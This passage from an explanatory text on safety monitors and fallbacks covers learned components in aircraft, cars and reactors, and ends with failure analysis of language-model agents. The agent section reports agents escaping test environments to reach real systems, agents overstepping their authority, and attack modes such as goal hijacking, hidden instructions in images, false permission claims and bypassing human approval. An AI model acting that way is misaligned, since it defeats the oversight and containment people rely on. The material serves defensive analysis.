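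Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance, one using satellite navigation, one detecting the painted line with ordinary image processing, and one adding up measured accelerations. A selector chose the monitor with the most reliable current estimate, and a contingency manager then gave one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which reduced unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both programs met them.

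To provoke failures, they trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but gives no number of runs and no rate of failures or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can work but not how often. Taxiing is also a favourable case because the aircraft had independent measurements of the quantity that the network estimated, whereas a car has no satellite signal that gives the positions of pedestrians.

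### When a monitor may use learned outputs

An earlier design, Perception Simplex, detects obstacles using lidar and a conventional program that groups laser reflections into objects. According to Bansal and colleagues, the program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Engineers can use this to calculate how fast the car can drive and still stop in time. But the program cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

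A learned lane detector could supply that information, but safety standards generally prohibit a verified layer from relying on unverified outputs. If the same fault could mislead the learned component and its monitor, the monitor might fail exactly when the system needed it. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish learned functions by how they are connected to the obstacle detector that the safety layer guards:

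- The safety layer may use an independent function, which neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. They put lane detection in this group.
- It may not use an upstream function, such as an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because a fault there could reach both the detector and the safety layer.
- They leave out downstream functions, which use the detector's output, because the resulting loop would need a different analysis.

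With an independent function, the original guarantee survives: if only the obstacle detector fails, the car still avoids the collision. The cost appears when the lane detector fails too. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the system fail, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both detectors are faulty, the probability of system failure is

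- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer,
- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these come to 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and exclude it from the guarantee, since a car with a faulty lane detector is in danger anyway. But with these illustrative values, the risk nearly triples, from 0.20 to 0.56. For example, if the lane detector wrongly places a stalled car in the next lane, Perception Simplex would brake for it, while Synergistic Simplex might only ease off the accelerator.

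Independence here also means only that neither output feeds the other. In the experiment, one driving model produced both outputs from the same cameras and lidar, so glare or fog could cause both faults.

The researchers ran each design ten times in two simulated situations, both with a stationary obstacle that the learned driving model did not react to:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
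|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With lane information, the car completed seven routes instead of one, without a collision. The completed routes took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned model alone. The experiment assumed working sensors and correct lane detection, so it did not test the case in which the new design is weaker. The guarantee holds only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road.

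### Choosing a fallback

Designers have several kinds of fallback to choose from, and each depends on a different condition:

| Fallback | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The taxiing aircraft halts | Standing still is safe |
| Degrade | The car slows down or stops overtaking | The reduced mode leaves enough time or distance |
| Switch | A verified controller takes over | The backup works in the conditions that caused the alarm |
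| Abstain | An imaging tool gives no outline of the liver | Somebody else can do the task in time |
| Hand over | The car asks the driver to take control | The driver is attentive and has time to react |

Stopping is easy to verify, but on a motorway it can cause a rear-end collision. It is also a disruptive response to a false alarm, and the runway monitors raised many false alarms. Slowing down is often a better response to a doubtful alarm. Slowing from 50 to 40 kilometres per hour cuts the stopping distance of the car in the example from about 22 metres to about 15, and gives the monitor more time to confirm or withdraw the alarm.

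When a model abstains, a person or another component has to take over its task. If a model that outlines livers in medical scans abstains, a physician can draw the outline by hand a few minutes later. If a car's camera detector abstains, the braking system has only the radar. Handing over to the driver uses up distance, because the car keeps moving while the driver looks up and works out what is happening.

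When several recovery functions are available, ASTM requires an order of priority, for example by lowest risk. It also requires each function to be ready when the monitor selects it and to keep the system within its safety bounds. How much the monitor lowers the risk also depends on how often the fallback works in practice.

### Systems that cannot stop

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and park as a car can, so its recoverable set must consist of states from which it can keep flying safely. ASTM's example is a ground collision avoidance system like the one on US Air Force F-16 fighters. The system leaves the pilot in control until impact with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft's course is clear of the terrain. In this design the unverified component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

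The height an aircraft loses while levelling off is calculated like a car's braking distance. If the aircraft is descending at 30 metres per second and the manoeuvre slows the descent by 10 metres per second every second, it loses 45 metres before it levels off, plus 30 metres for each second of delay. A car's fallback is finished once the car has stopped, but an aircraft must still reach a runway. If neither the pilot nor the learned component can take back control, the fallback must fly the rest of the journey or another fallback must take over. F3269 therefore provides for switching from one recovery function to another.

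A recovery manoeuvre can also create a new hazard, such as a climb into the path of another aircraft. Collins Aerospace later worked on a learned function to avoid other aircraft. Cofer (2023) reports that, in a mathematical analysis, the network turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but not from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Halting would not correct that error. The project's design provided a conventional avoidance function as the alternative, which would have to find a safe turn itself.

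### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car of the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat. US accident investigators reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

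| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
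| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 29 metres. But the system discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. The system's specification also did not cover pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

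The system identified the hazard only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not warn her that the delay had begun.

The delay used up all the remaining time. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. From 43 mph, that gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, so only immediate full braking could have stopped it in time. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, so reaching that level took 1.4 seconds. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard even to lessen the impact. It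 sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began a gradual slowdown.

Volvo, which made the car, had equipped it with emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. F3269 addresses the second problem by requiring a switch that passes on exactly one command at a time. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In 17 of them, the system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

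That left the operator as the only fallback. She had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

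After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot prevent a collision. It also left Volvo's warning and emergency braking systems available during automated driving.

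## How much a monitor lowers system risk

A monitor lowers risk when it catches a failure and the fallback then works. It adds risk when it triggers a fallback that nobody needed. One formula covers both effects and gives the risk that remains on each demand:

residual risk = p(1 − c·r) + (1 − p)·a·h

- p is the probability that the monitored function fails on a demand.
- c is the monitor's coverage, the share of those failures that it detects in time.
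- r is the probability that the fallback works after a justified alarm.
- a is the false-alarm rate, the share of correctly handled demands on which the monitor raises an alarm anyway.
- h is the probability that an unneeded fallback does harm comparable to that of a failure.

In the braking example, the camera detector and the radar tend to miss the same pedestrians, and both miss on 0.002 of demands. The software and the brakes add 0.00011, which a monitor of the sensors does not reduce. Suppose r is 0.95, a is 0.05 and h is 0.001:

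| Source of risk per demand | No monitor | c = 0.8 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failures that still cause harm | 0.00200 | 0.00048 | 0.00143 |
| Unneeded fallbacks | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Software and brake failures | 0.00011 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
| Total | 0.00211 | 0.00064 | 0.00159 |

The monitor with a coverage of 0.8 removes 70 percent of the risk, and the one with 0.3 removes a quarter. A monitor that performs poorly in the same conditions as the sensors may have a coverage of 0.3 or lower.

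An engineer could measure a coverage of 0.8 and still get the result in the last column. Suppose the camera detector misses 1,000 pedestrians in a test and the monitor flags 800 of those misses. The radar detects 740 of those 800 pedestrians. Both sensors miss 200 of the 1,000, most of them half hidden by parked vans, and the monitor flags only 60 of these 200. Its coverage is 0.8 for the camera detector's errors but 0.3 for the errors that lead to accidents, and the second figure is the one to use in the formula.

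### The break-even point

The monitor does more harm than good when unneeded fallbacks cost more than the prevented failures save, which happens when a exceeds

p·c·r / ((1 − p)·h)

With a coverage of 0.8, this limit is 1.52. A false-alarm rate can't exceed 1, so the monitor would be worth having even if it triggered the fallback on every demand. With a coverage of 0.3, the limit is 0.57. The result depends heavily on h. If an unneeded fallback does harm once in 100 times instead of once in 1,000, the limits fall to 0.15 and 0.057, so the weaker monitor's false-alarm rate of 0.05 is only just acceptable. The runway monitors of Dario and colleagues, used together, rejected about 39 percent of the detector's correct answers.

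This calculation overstates the monitor's benefit because it counts only false alarms on demands. A car spends most of its time with no pedestrian in its path, and the monitor can raise false alarms then too. Suppose the car meets one demand a month and the monitor triggers one unneeded fallback a day. If h is still 0.001, thirty fallbacks add 0.03 to the risk per demand, about twenty times the 0.0015 that the better monitor saves. The monitor would break even at about three unneeded fallbacks every two months.

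Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found the same asymmetry in reactor shutdown systems. If demands are rare, missed demands add little to the yearly risk, but the rarity of demands does not reduce the harm from unnecessary shutdowns. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) accounts for such harm in its general definition of safety gain, which compares the system's safety with and without the monitor. If each event's safety is scored from 0 to 1, the gain can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the monitor has made the system less safe.

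### How established practice credits monitoring

Safety engineers had a method for estimating how much a monitor lowers risk long before they had to monitor neural networks. Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) extends an FMEA with the failure rate of each part and the probability that automatic diagnostics detect each failure while the system is running. William Goble and other engineers, now at the safety consultancy exida, began to develop it in 1988.

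The main result is the diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Suppose a brake controller has 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours and its diagnostics detect 900 of them. The diagnostic coverage is 90 percent, and 100 failures per billion hours remain undetected. An undetected failure lasts until somebody tests the part. If undetected failures occur at a small rate λ and the part is tested every T hours, the average probability that it is already broken when it is needed is about λ·T/2. Here λ is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the probability is about 0.0004 with a yearly test and 0.00004 with a monthly one.

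A monitor can also break without anyone noticing, because the car still drives normally. Engineers call this a latent failure because it does no harm until the monitored component fails too. If the monitor breaks once in 10,000 hours on average and a workshop tests it every 1,000 hours, it is out of action about 5 percent of the time, which lowers its effective coverage from 0.8 to 0.76. If nobody tests it during 10,000 hours of driving, it is out of action for 37 percent of that time on average, and its effective coverage is about 0.5. A self-test each time the car starts makes the loss negligible. The test could feed the monitor a recorded input that must trigger an alarm. This would show that the monitor is running, but not that its coverage is still 0.8.

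Diagnostic coverage in an FMEDA measures the detection of hardware faults, such as a corrupted memory cell, and analysts take the failure rates from databases of hardware parts. It is therefore different from the c of a monitor for a learned component. A car maker could truthfully claim 99 percent diagnostic coverage for the detector's computer even if the diagnostics caught none of the detector's wrong answers.

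The joint AIAG and VDA handbook supplements the ordinary FMEA with an FMEA for monitoring and system response. The supplement replaces the design FMEA's detection rating, which covers tests before release, with a monitoring rating for what the system or the driver can detect during operation. It also replaces the occurrence rating with the frequency of the cause in use. Detecting a failure too late to respond earns no credit, so the monitoring rating roughly combines c and r. The team also records the effect after the response, for example "car slows down and a warning light comes on" instead of "car hits the pedestrian". The false-alarm rate has no rating of its own, so analysts have to list false alarms in a separate row as a failure mode of the monitor.

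Aircraft guidelines allow a lower development assurance level for the operational part of a function when a monitor checks it. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a function that needs Level A can consist of an operational part developed to Level C and a monitor developed to Level A. This large reduction is reasonable only if the two parts rarely fail together.

### Why a component and its monitor fail together

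If two components can both fail, the probability that they fail on the same demand is

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that each component fails on a demand of a given kind. The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. For the camera detector and the radar, the product is 0.0005 and the covariance 0.0015, so three quarters of the joint misses come from the second term. Engineers rarely know the covariance, and measuring it takes about as many demands as testing the whole system.

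Experiments with conventional software support this model. *Mitigating potential deviations*, a guide for developers of self-driving cars by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, summarises studies in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs could improve reliability significantly, but usually by much less than if they had failed independently. One explanation is that separate teams make similar mistakes on the inherently hard parts of a problem. The guide advises engineers to measure the correlation between failures where they can, and never to assume that it is zero.

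Littlewood and Rushby think people have drawn too negative a conclusion from these studies. A second component can prevent many accidents even if its failures are correlated with those of the first. Airbus aircraft have flown for decades with diverse flight control software, apparently without a critical failure where the diversity was in place. But this shows only that diversity works on average, and an engineer can't use it to calculate the benefit for a particular system.

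Few studies have measured how often a learned component and its monitor fail together. The runway experiment suggests that the same condition can degrade both. Under heavy image noise, the detector made far more errors, and the monitor of its internal features caught a much smaller share of them.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance in one special case. They started from the protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its required failure probability was 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler. An assessor might reasonably believe that a channel like that will never fail through a design fault.

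Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, whatever the demand. A failure of A on this demand, even a very hard one, is therefore no evidence about whether B is perfect.
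4. The two probabilities can be multiplied, and P(system fails) ≤ p_A · p_B.

If channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and channel B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The same multiplication would not be valid for two fallible channels.

B is "perfect" if it never violates the critical safety properties, even if it doesn't match every line of its specification. The result assumes that those properties are the right ones, that little machinery connects the channels, and that p_A and p_B are known. It leaves out hardware failures. In practice, assessors estimate p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be linked. For example, an assessor who sees A fail a test may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and may then trust B less.

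Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

They consider 10⁻⁵ a plausible and cautious value for C. With 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, the product of A and B is 10⁻⁵, and adding C gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays at about 10⁻⁵ because C is now much larger than the product. They say this could mean either that claims of extreme reliability deserve suspicion or that C is too crude, because it combines real common faults with assessors' linked doubts.

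In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo offered an alternative that needs no such term. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent confident that p_B is too, can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The method multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts, of 5 and 10 percent. However, a 15 percent doubt is large next to a claim of 10⁻⁸, and the method does not limit how badly the system might perform if the claim is false.

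None of this helps much with a learned monitor. A monitor that misses a fifth of the detector's failures is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A, as if there were no monitor. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) likewise restricts the bound to special cases in which the second channel is simple enough that it might be perfect.

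For a component that works continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace the failure probability per demand with a rate. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

M + F_A · P_B

where F_A is the component's failure rate, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. With F_A at 10⁻⁵ per hour and P_B at 10⁻³, the second term is 10⁻⁸. If a shared sensor fails dangerously at 10⁻⁷ per hour, it causes ten times as many undetected failures as the rest of the design. Proving the monitor correct would not remove any of them.

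### Guards that have to see

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this thinking to learned components. Conventional assurance requires engineers to understand almost everything a critical component can do, and they can't understand a neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to trust the network as little as possible and rely more on simpler guards around it, arranged in several layers. They do not rely on the layers failing independently, because nobody can validate that claim.

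Guards are harder to build when they depend on perception. Some need no camera, such as the short program that stops the detector from slowing the car by more than 10 kilometres per hour. But a guard against missed pedestrians has to detect pedestrians, and Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a guard may itself have to use machine learning. It should then differ from the main component as much as possible, and engineers can no longer argue that it is possibly perfect.

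One compromise is to have the monitor check a simpler property. For example, the lidar program in Perception Simplex detects obstacles without recognising what they are, though this causes some needless stops.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov recommend different training data, network designs, software tools and teams for guards that must learn. They tried some of these ideas on two vehicles. A converted golf cart measured distances with both lidar and a stereo camera. With only two measurements, a disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong, so the designers trusted the lidar and used the camera as a check. On a model car, one network classified the track as straight or corner, then passed the steering to a network specialised for that type of section. Early results were clearly better than with a single network, but the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialist, a failure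 mode that the single network did not have.

### When a better component weakens its monitor

If engineers could assess a component and its monitor separately and multiply the results, they would need much less testing. They might need only 300 demands to show that the component fails on fewer than 1 in 100, and 300 staged failures to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100. Testing the whole system to the equivalent standard, fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, would take 30,000 demands. Engineers could also then retrain the component without retesting the monitor.

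Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether the monitor's result carries over. They trained a neural network to drive a car in the simulator CARLA and saved five versions during training. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar to track obstacles ahead and braked if the car got too close. Each version drove 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each, for a total of 2,400 test trips.

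The researchers first recorded every trip without the monitor, up to a crash or the destination. They then replayed the same driving with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Coverage is the share of crashes that it prevented. The second and fifth versions compare as follows:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor: 2nd / 5th | Coverage: 2nd / 5th | Crashes per km with monitor: 2nd / 5th |
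|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.57 | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.192 / 0.220 |

The fifth version crashed less often than the second in all four kinds of traffic without the monitor, but more often in all four with it. In traffic with twice the vehicles, it caused 26 percent fewer crashes without the monitor and 18 percent more with it. The small difference in normal traffic could be chance, since it comes from 600 trips per version. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage was the same as on the second version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the monitored fifth version, averaged over all traffic, but the actual figure was 0.174.

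Terrosi and colleagues explain that the trained car got into fewer dangerous situations, but that more of these were of a kind the monitor couldn't handle. This explains the lower coverage, but doesn't fully explain the extra crashes. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 failures, and retraining removes 50 of those 80. Coverage falls from 80 to 60 percent, but the same 20 failures get through. For the number of missed failures to rise, the retrained component must also fail in new ways that the monitor misses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov warn that retraining can cause such regressions even when average performance improves.

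The experiment has clear limits. The car was a very bad driver, and even the best version crashed about once every 3 kilometres in normal traffic. All five versions came from one training run, and comparing the second with the fifth gives an unfavourable picture, because the monitored car did become safer between the first version and the fifth. The replay method allowed the monitor to prevent crashes but never to cause them. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 percent of safe frames. At ten frames a second, that averages one false-alarm frame every 10 to 25 seconds, so a real car with this monitor would often brake needlessly. The researchers offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Because it can occur, a coverage figure for one version should not be applied to the next without a new test. The researchers conclude that engineers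 must assess the component and the monitor together after every change.

### What false alarms do to people

In the braking example, both sensors miss on 200 of 100,000 demands. The better monitor raises 160 justified alarms and 4,990 false ones, so only about 3 in 100 alarms are justified, even before counting any on empty roads.

If the fallback depends on the driver, this lowers r. If drivers respond to only half the alarms they would otherwise have acted on, r falls from 0.95 to 0.475 and the total risk rises from 0.00064 to about 0.0014. If they switch the monitor off, the risk returns to 0.0021. Making a monitor more sensitive can therefore raise c and still increase the risk, because drivers respond less often.

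Designers sometimes suppress an alarm in advance. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. The investigators recommended that the low-fuel warning never be suppressed. Uber said that its one-second delay before braking in Tempe was also meant to avoid false alarms. Both cases concern designers' decisions and don't show how often drivers or pilots ignore an alarm.

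A false alarm can also come when operators most need the system. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and attributed them to a failed data connection. The roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays.

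The monitor had worked as specified, but whoever chose its limit had not allowed for an aircraft in that much trouble. False alarms and danger had a common cause, so multiplying the average a by the average h would have understated the risk. Suppose that on 1 percent of demands conditions are so extreme that the monitor always raises a false alarm, and the fallback then causes harm one time in ten. Those demands alone add 0.001 to the risk per demand, twenty times the 0.00005 in the braking example.

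For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby would monitor how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. This would give an earlier warning with few false alarms, and a false alarm would only require the pilots to follow a troubleshooting procedure. For the A300, they doubt that anyone could have built a sufficiently accurate monitor from the available data. They would have changed the design instead, for example by adding checksums to the data or using a fault-tolerant data connection.

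## Failure analysis and monitoring of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, and reads the result before choosing the next one. The camera detector only reports what it finds and leaves the braking to other components, but an agent acts on its own answers. An analyst therefore has to draw the system boundary around the model, the tools the agent can call, the memory it keeps between steps and sessions, the permissions of the account it uses, any other agents it works with, and the people who approve its actions.

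Harm can arise from the interaction between retrieval, the language model and the user, even when none of them appears to have failed on its own. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

Agents are also less repeatable than detectors. In the formula p = Σ w(x) · f(x), f(x) was always 0 or 1 for a fixed detector, but it can take any value in between for an agent, which may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that two runs of GPT-4o-mini with identical settings disagreed on about 15 percent of outcome labels, even with random sampling turned off.

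### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels. The table gives one of their failure modes for each:

| Level | Failure mode | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Component | Model states something that no source supports | Missing citations; contradictions with the source | Check the source before using the claim |
| 2. Operational loop | Agent relies on outdated or planted memory | The same unsupported claim keeps coming back | Filter what enters memory; let old entries expire |
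| 3. Conduct | Agent takes an unsafe action | The target does not match the task | Few permissions; an independent check before each action |
| 4. Network and governance | Facts get lost as agents pass summaries to each other | Answers get worse with each handoff | Pass on the source text; use fewer handoffs |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. An agent that repeats a failed call 200 times has a loop failure, even if it has permission for every call. A single forbidden call is a conduct failure, even if the agent stopped when it should have. Pan and colleagues advise companies to describe an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as they would an untrusted account's.

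A serious incident can involve all four levels. In 2026, agents in cyber evaluations reached real systems outside the test environment. Pan and colleagues treat these incidents as containment failures.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) starts from attacks instead. Version 2.0, from June, adds seven failure modes to a list from April 2025, after the company's testers spent a year attacking deployed agents. Most of the seven fit into the four levels. Compromised plugins and abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools affect components. Misleading material early in a session affects the loop by biasing later steps. Goal hijacking and images with hidden instructions lead to bad conduct, and an agent that claims false permissions to another agent exploits the network. The seventh, disclosure of how the system works, may do no harm by itself,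 but Microsoft's testers found that it enabled many of their most damaging attacks.

An analyst who used only Microsoft's list would overlook mistakes that an agent makes without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events, of which 92 are safety failures with no attacker. Microsoft's tests give much more detail than the registry about human approval, the control that testers bypassed most consistently. People who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading, and a series of small steps can add up to harm even though no single step seems to need review.

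### An agent that edits a customer database

Suppose a company's customer-service agent can look up records, change them, add credit to accounts and delete records. With fictitious numbers, a short FMEA might contain these rows, ranked by severity and then by how hard the effect is to reverse:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | End effect | Can the company undo it? | Severity | Failures in 100,000 tasks | Hours to repair each |
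|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts outside its authority | Its account allows deletion, though no task needs it | Thousands of records disappear | Only from a backup, without the newest data | I | 2 | 2,000 |
| Repeats an action | The credit tool times out after adding the credit | Customer receives the credit several times | Until the customer spends it | II | 100 | 2 |
| Changes the wrong record | Two customers have the same name | Parcel goes to the wrong address | Until the parcel leaves | II | 200 | 1 |
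| Uses stale memory | The agent saved an address in an earlier session | The old address replaces the new one | Yes, from the change log | III | 300 | 0.5 |

Severity I means a loss that affects many customers, severity II means a loss of money or goods, and severity III means an error in one record that staff can correct.

The four rows total 4,550 hours of repair work (4,000 + 200 + 200 + 150), and the rarest failure causes 88 percent of it. Halving the model's errors of every kind would save 2,275 hours, while removing the permission to delete would save 4,000 hours without changing the model. That permission is the critical component, and an analyst who listed only the model's errors would have missed it.

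The agent needs its other tools, so the company can't remove them, but it can limit what they do. If the update tool can access only the logged-in customer's record, the agent cannot change somebody else's address even when the model confuses two names. If every credit has a request number, the database can ignore repeats. To catch stale memory, a guard can check just before a write whether the record has changed since the agent last read it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) points out that such a change does not always make the planned action unsafe. A new phone number, for example, is no reason to refuse a credit, so a guard that blocked every write after a change would raise false alarms.

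### One success and twenty successes

The failure rates in the table are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. Published measurements show what it should look for. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after leaving out 24 that contained errors. Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

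| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | They ran each task five times | Low for all models |
| Robustness | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2 | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | They asked the agent how confident it was | Confidence matches average success better in recent models, but on GAIA it separates successes from failures no better than before |
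| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and rated their severity | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs per task, five successes score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time on each task should score 0, but with only five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

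Overall reliability, which combines the first three dimensions, improved only a little over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still get a good score. They ran the models in only one agent program per benchmark, and another program could give different results.

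Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 507 tasks 20 times. The tasks come from five kinds of business, including retail, car insurance and a bank's internal IT support. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database, and a program then checks whether the database has all the required changes and no others.

| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
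|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B completed 89 percent of the tasks at least once. A demonstration that shows one success per task would make it look excellent.

The second column also shows that Claude Opus 5's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. It completed 47.5 percent of the tasks in all 20 runs, but would have completed only about 0.03 percent of them if it had a 66.5 percent chance on every task. A company could therefore limit it to the kinds of task it handles well. However, 20 successes in 20 runs of a task show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent fails on that task less than about 14 percent of the time.

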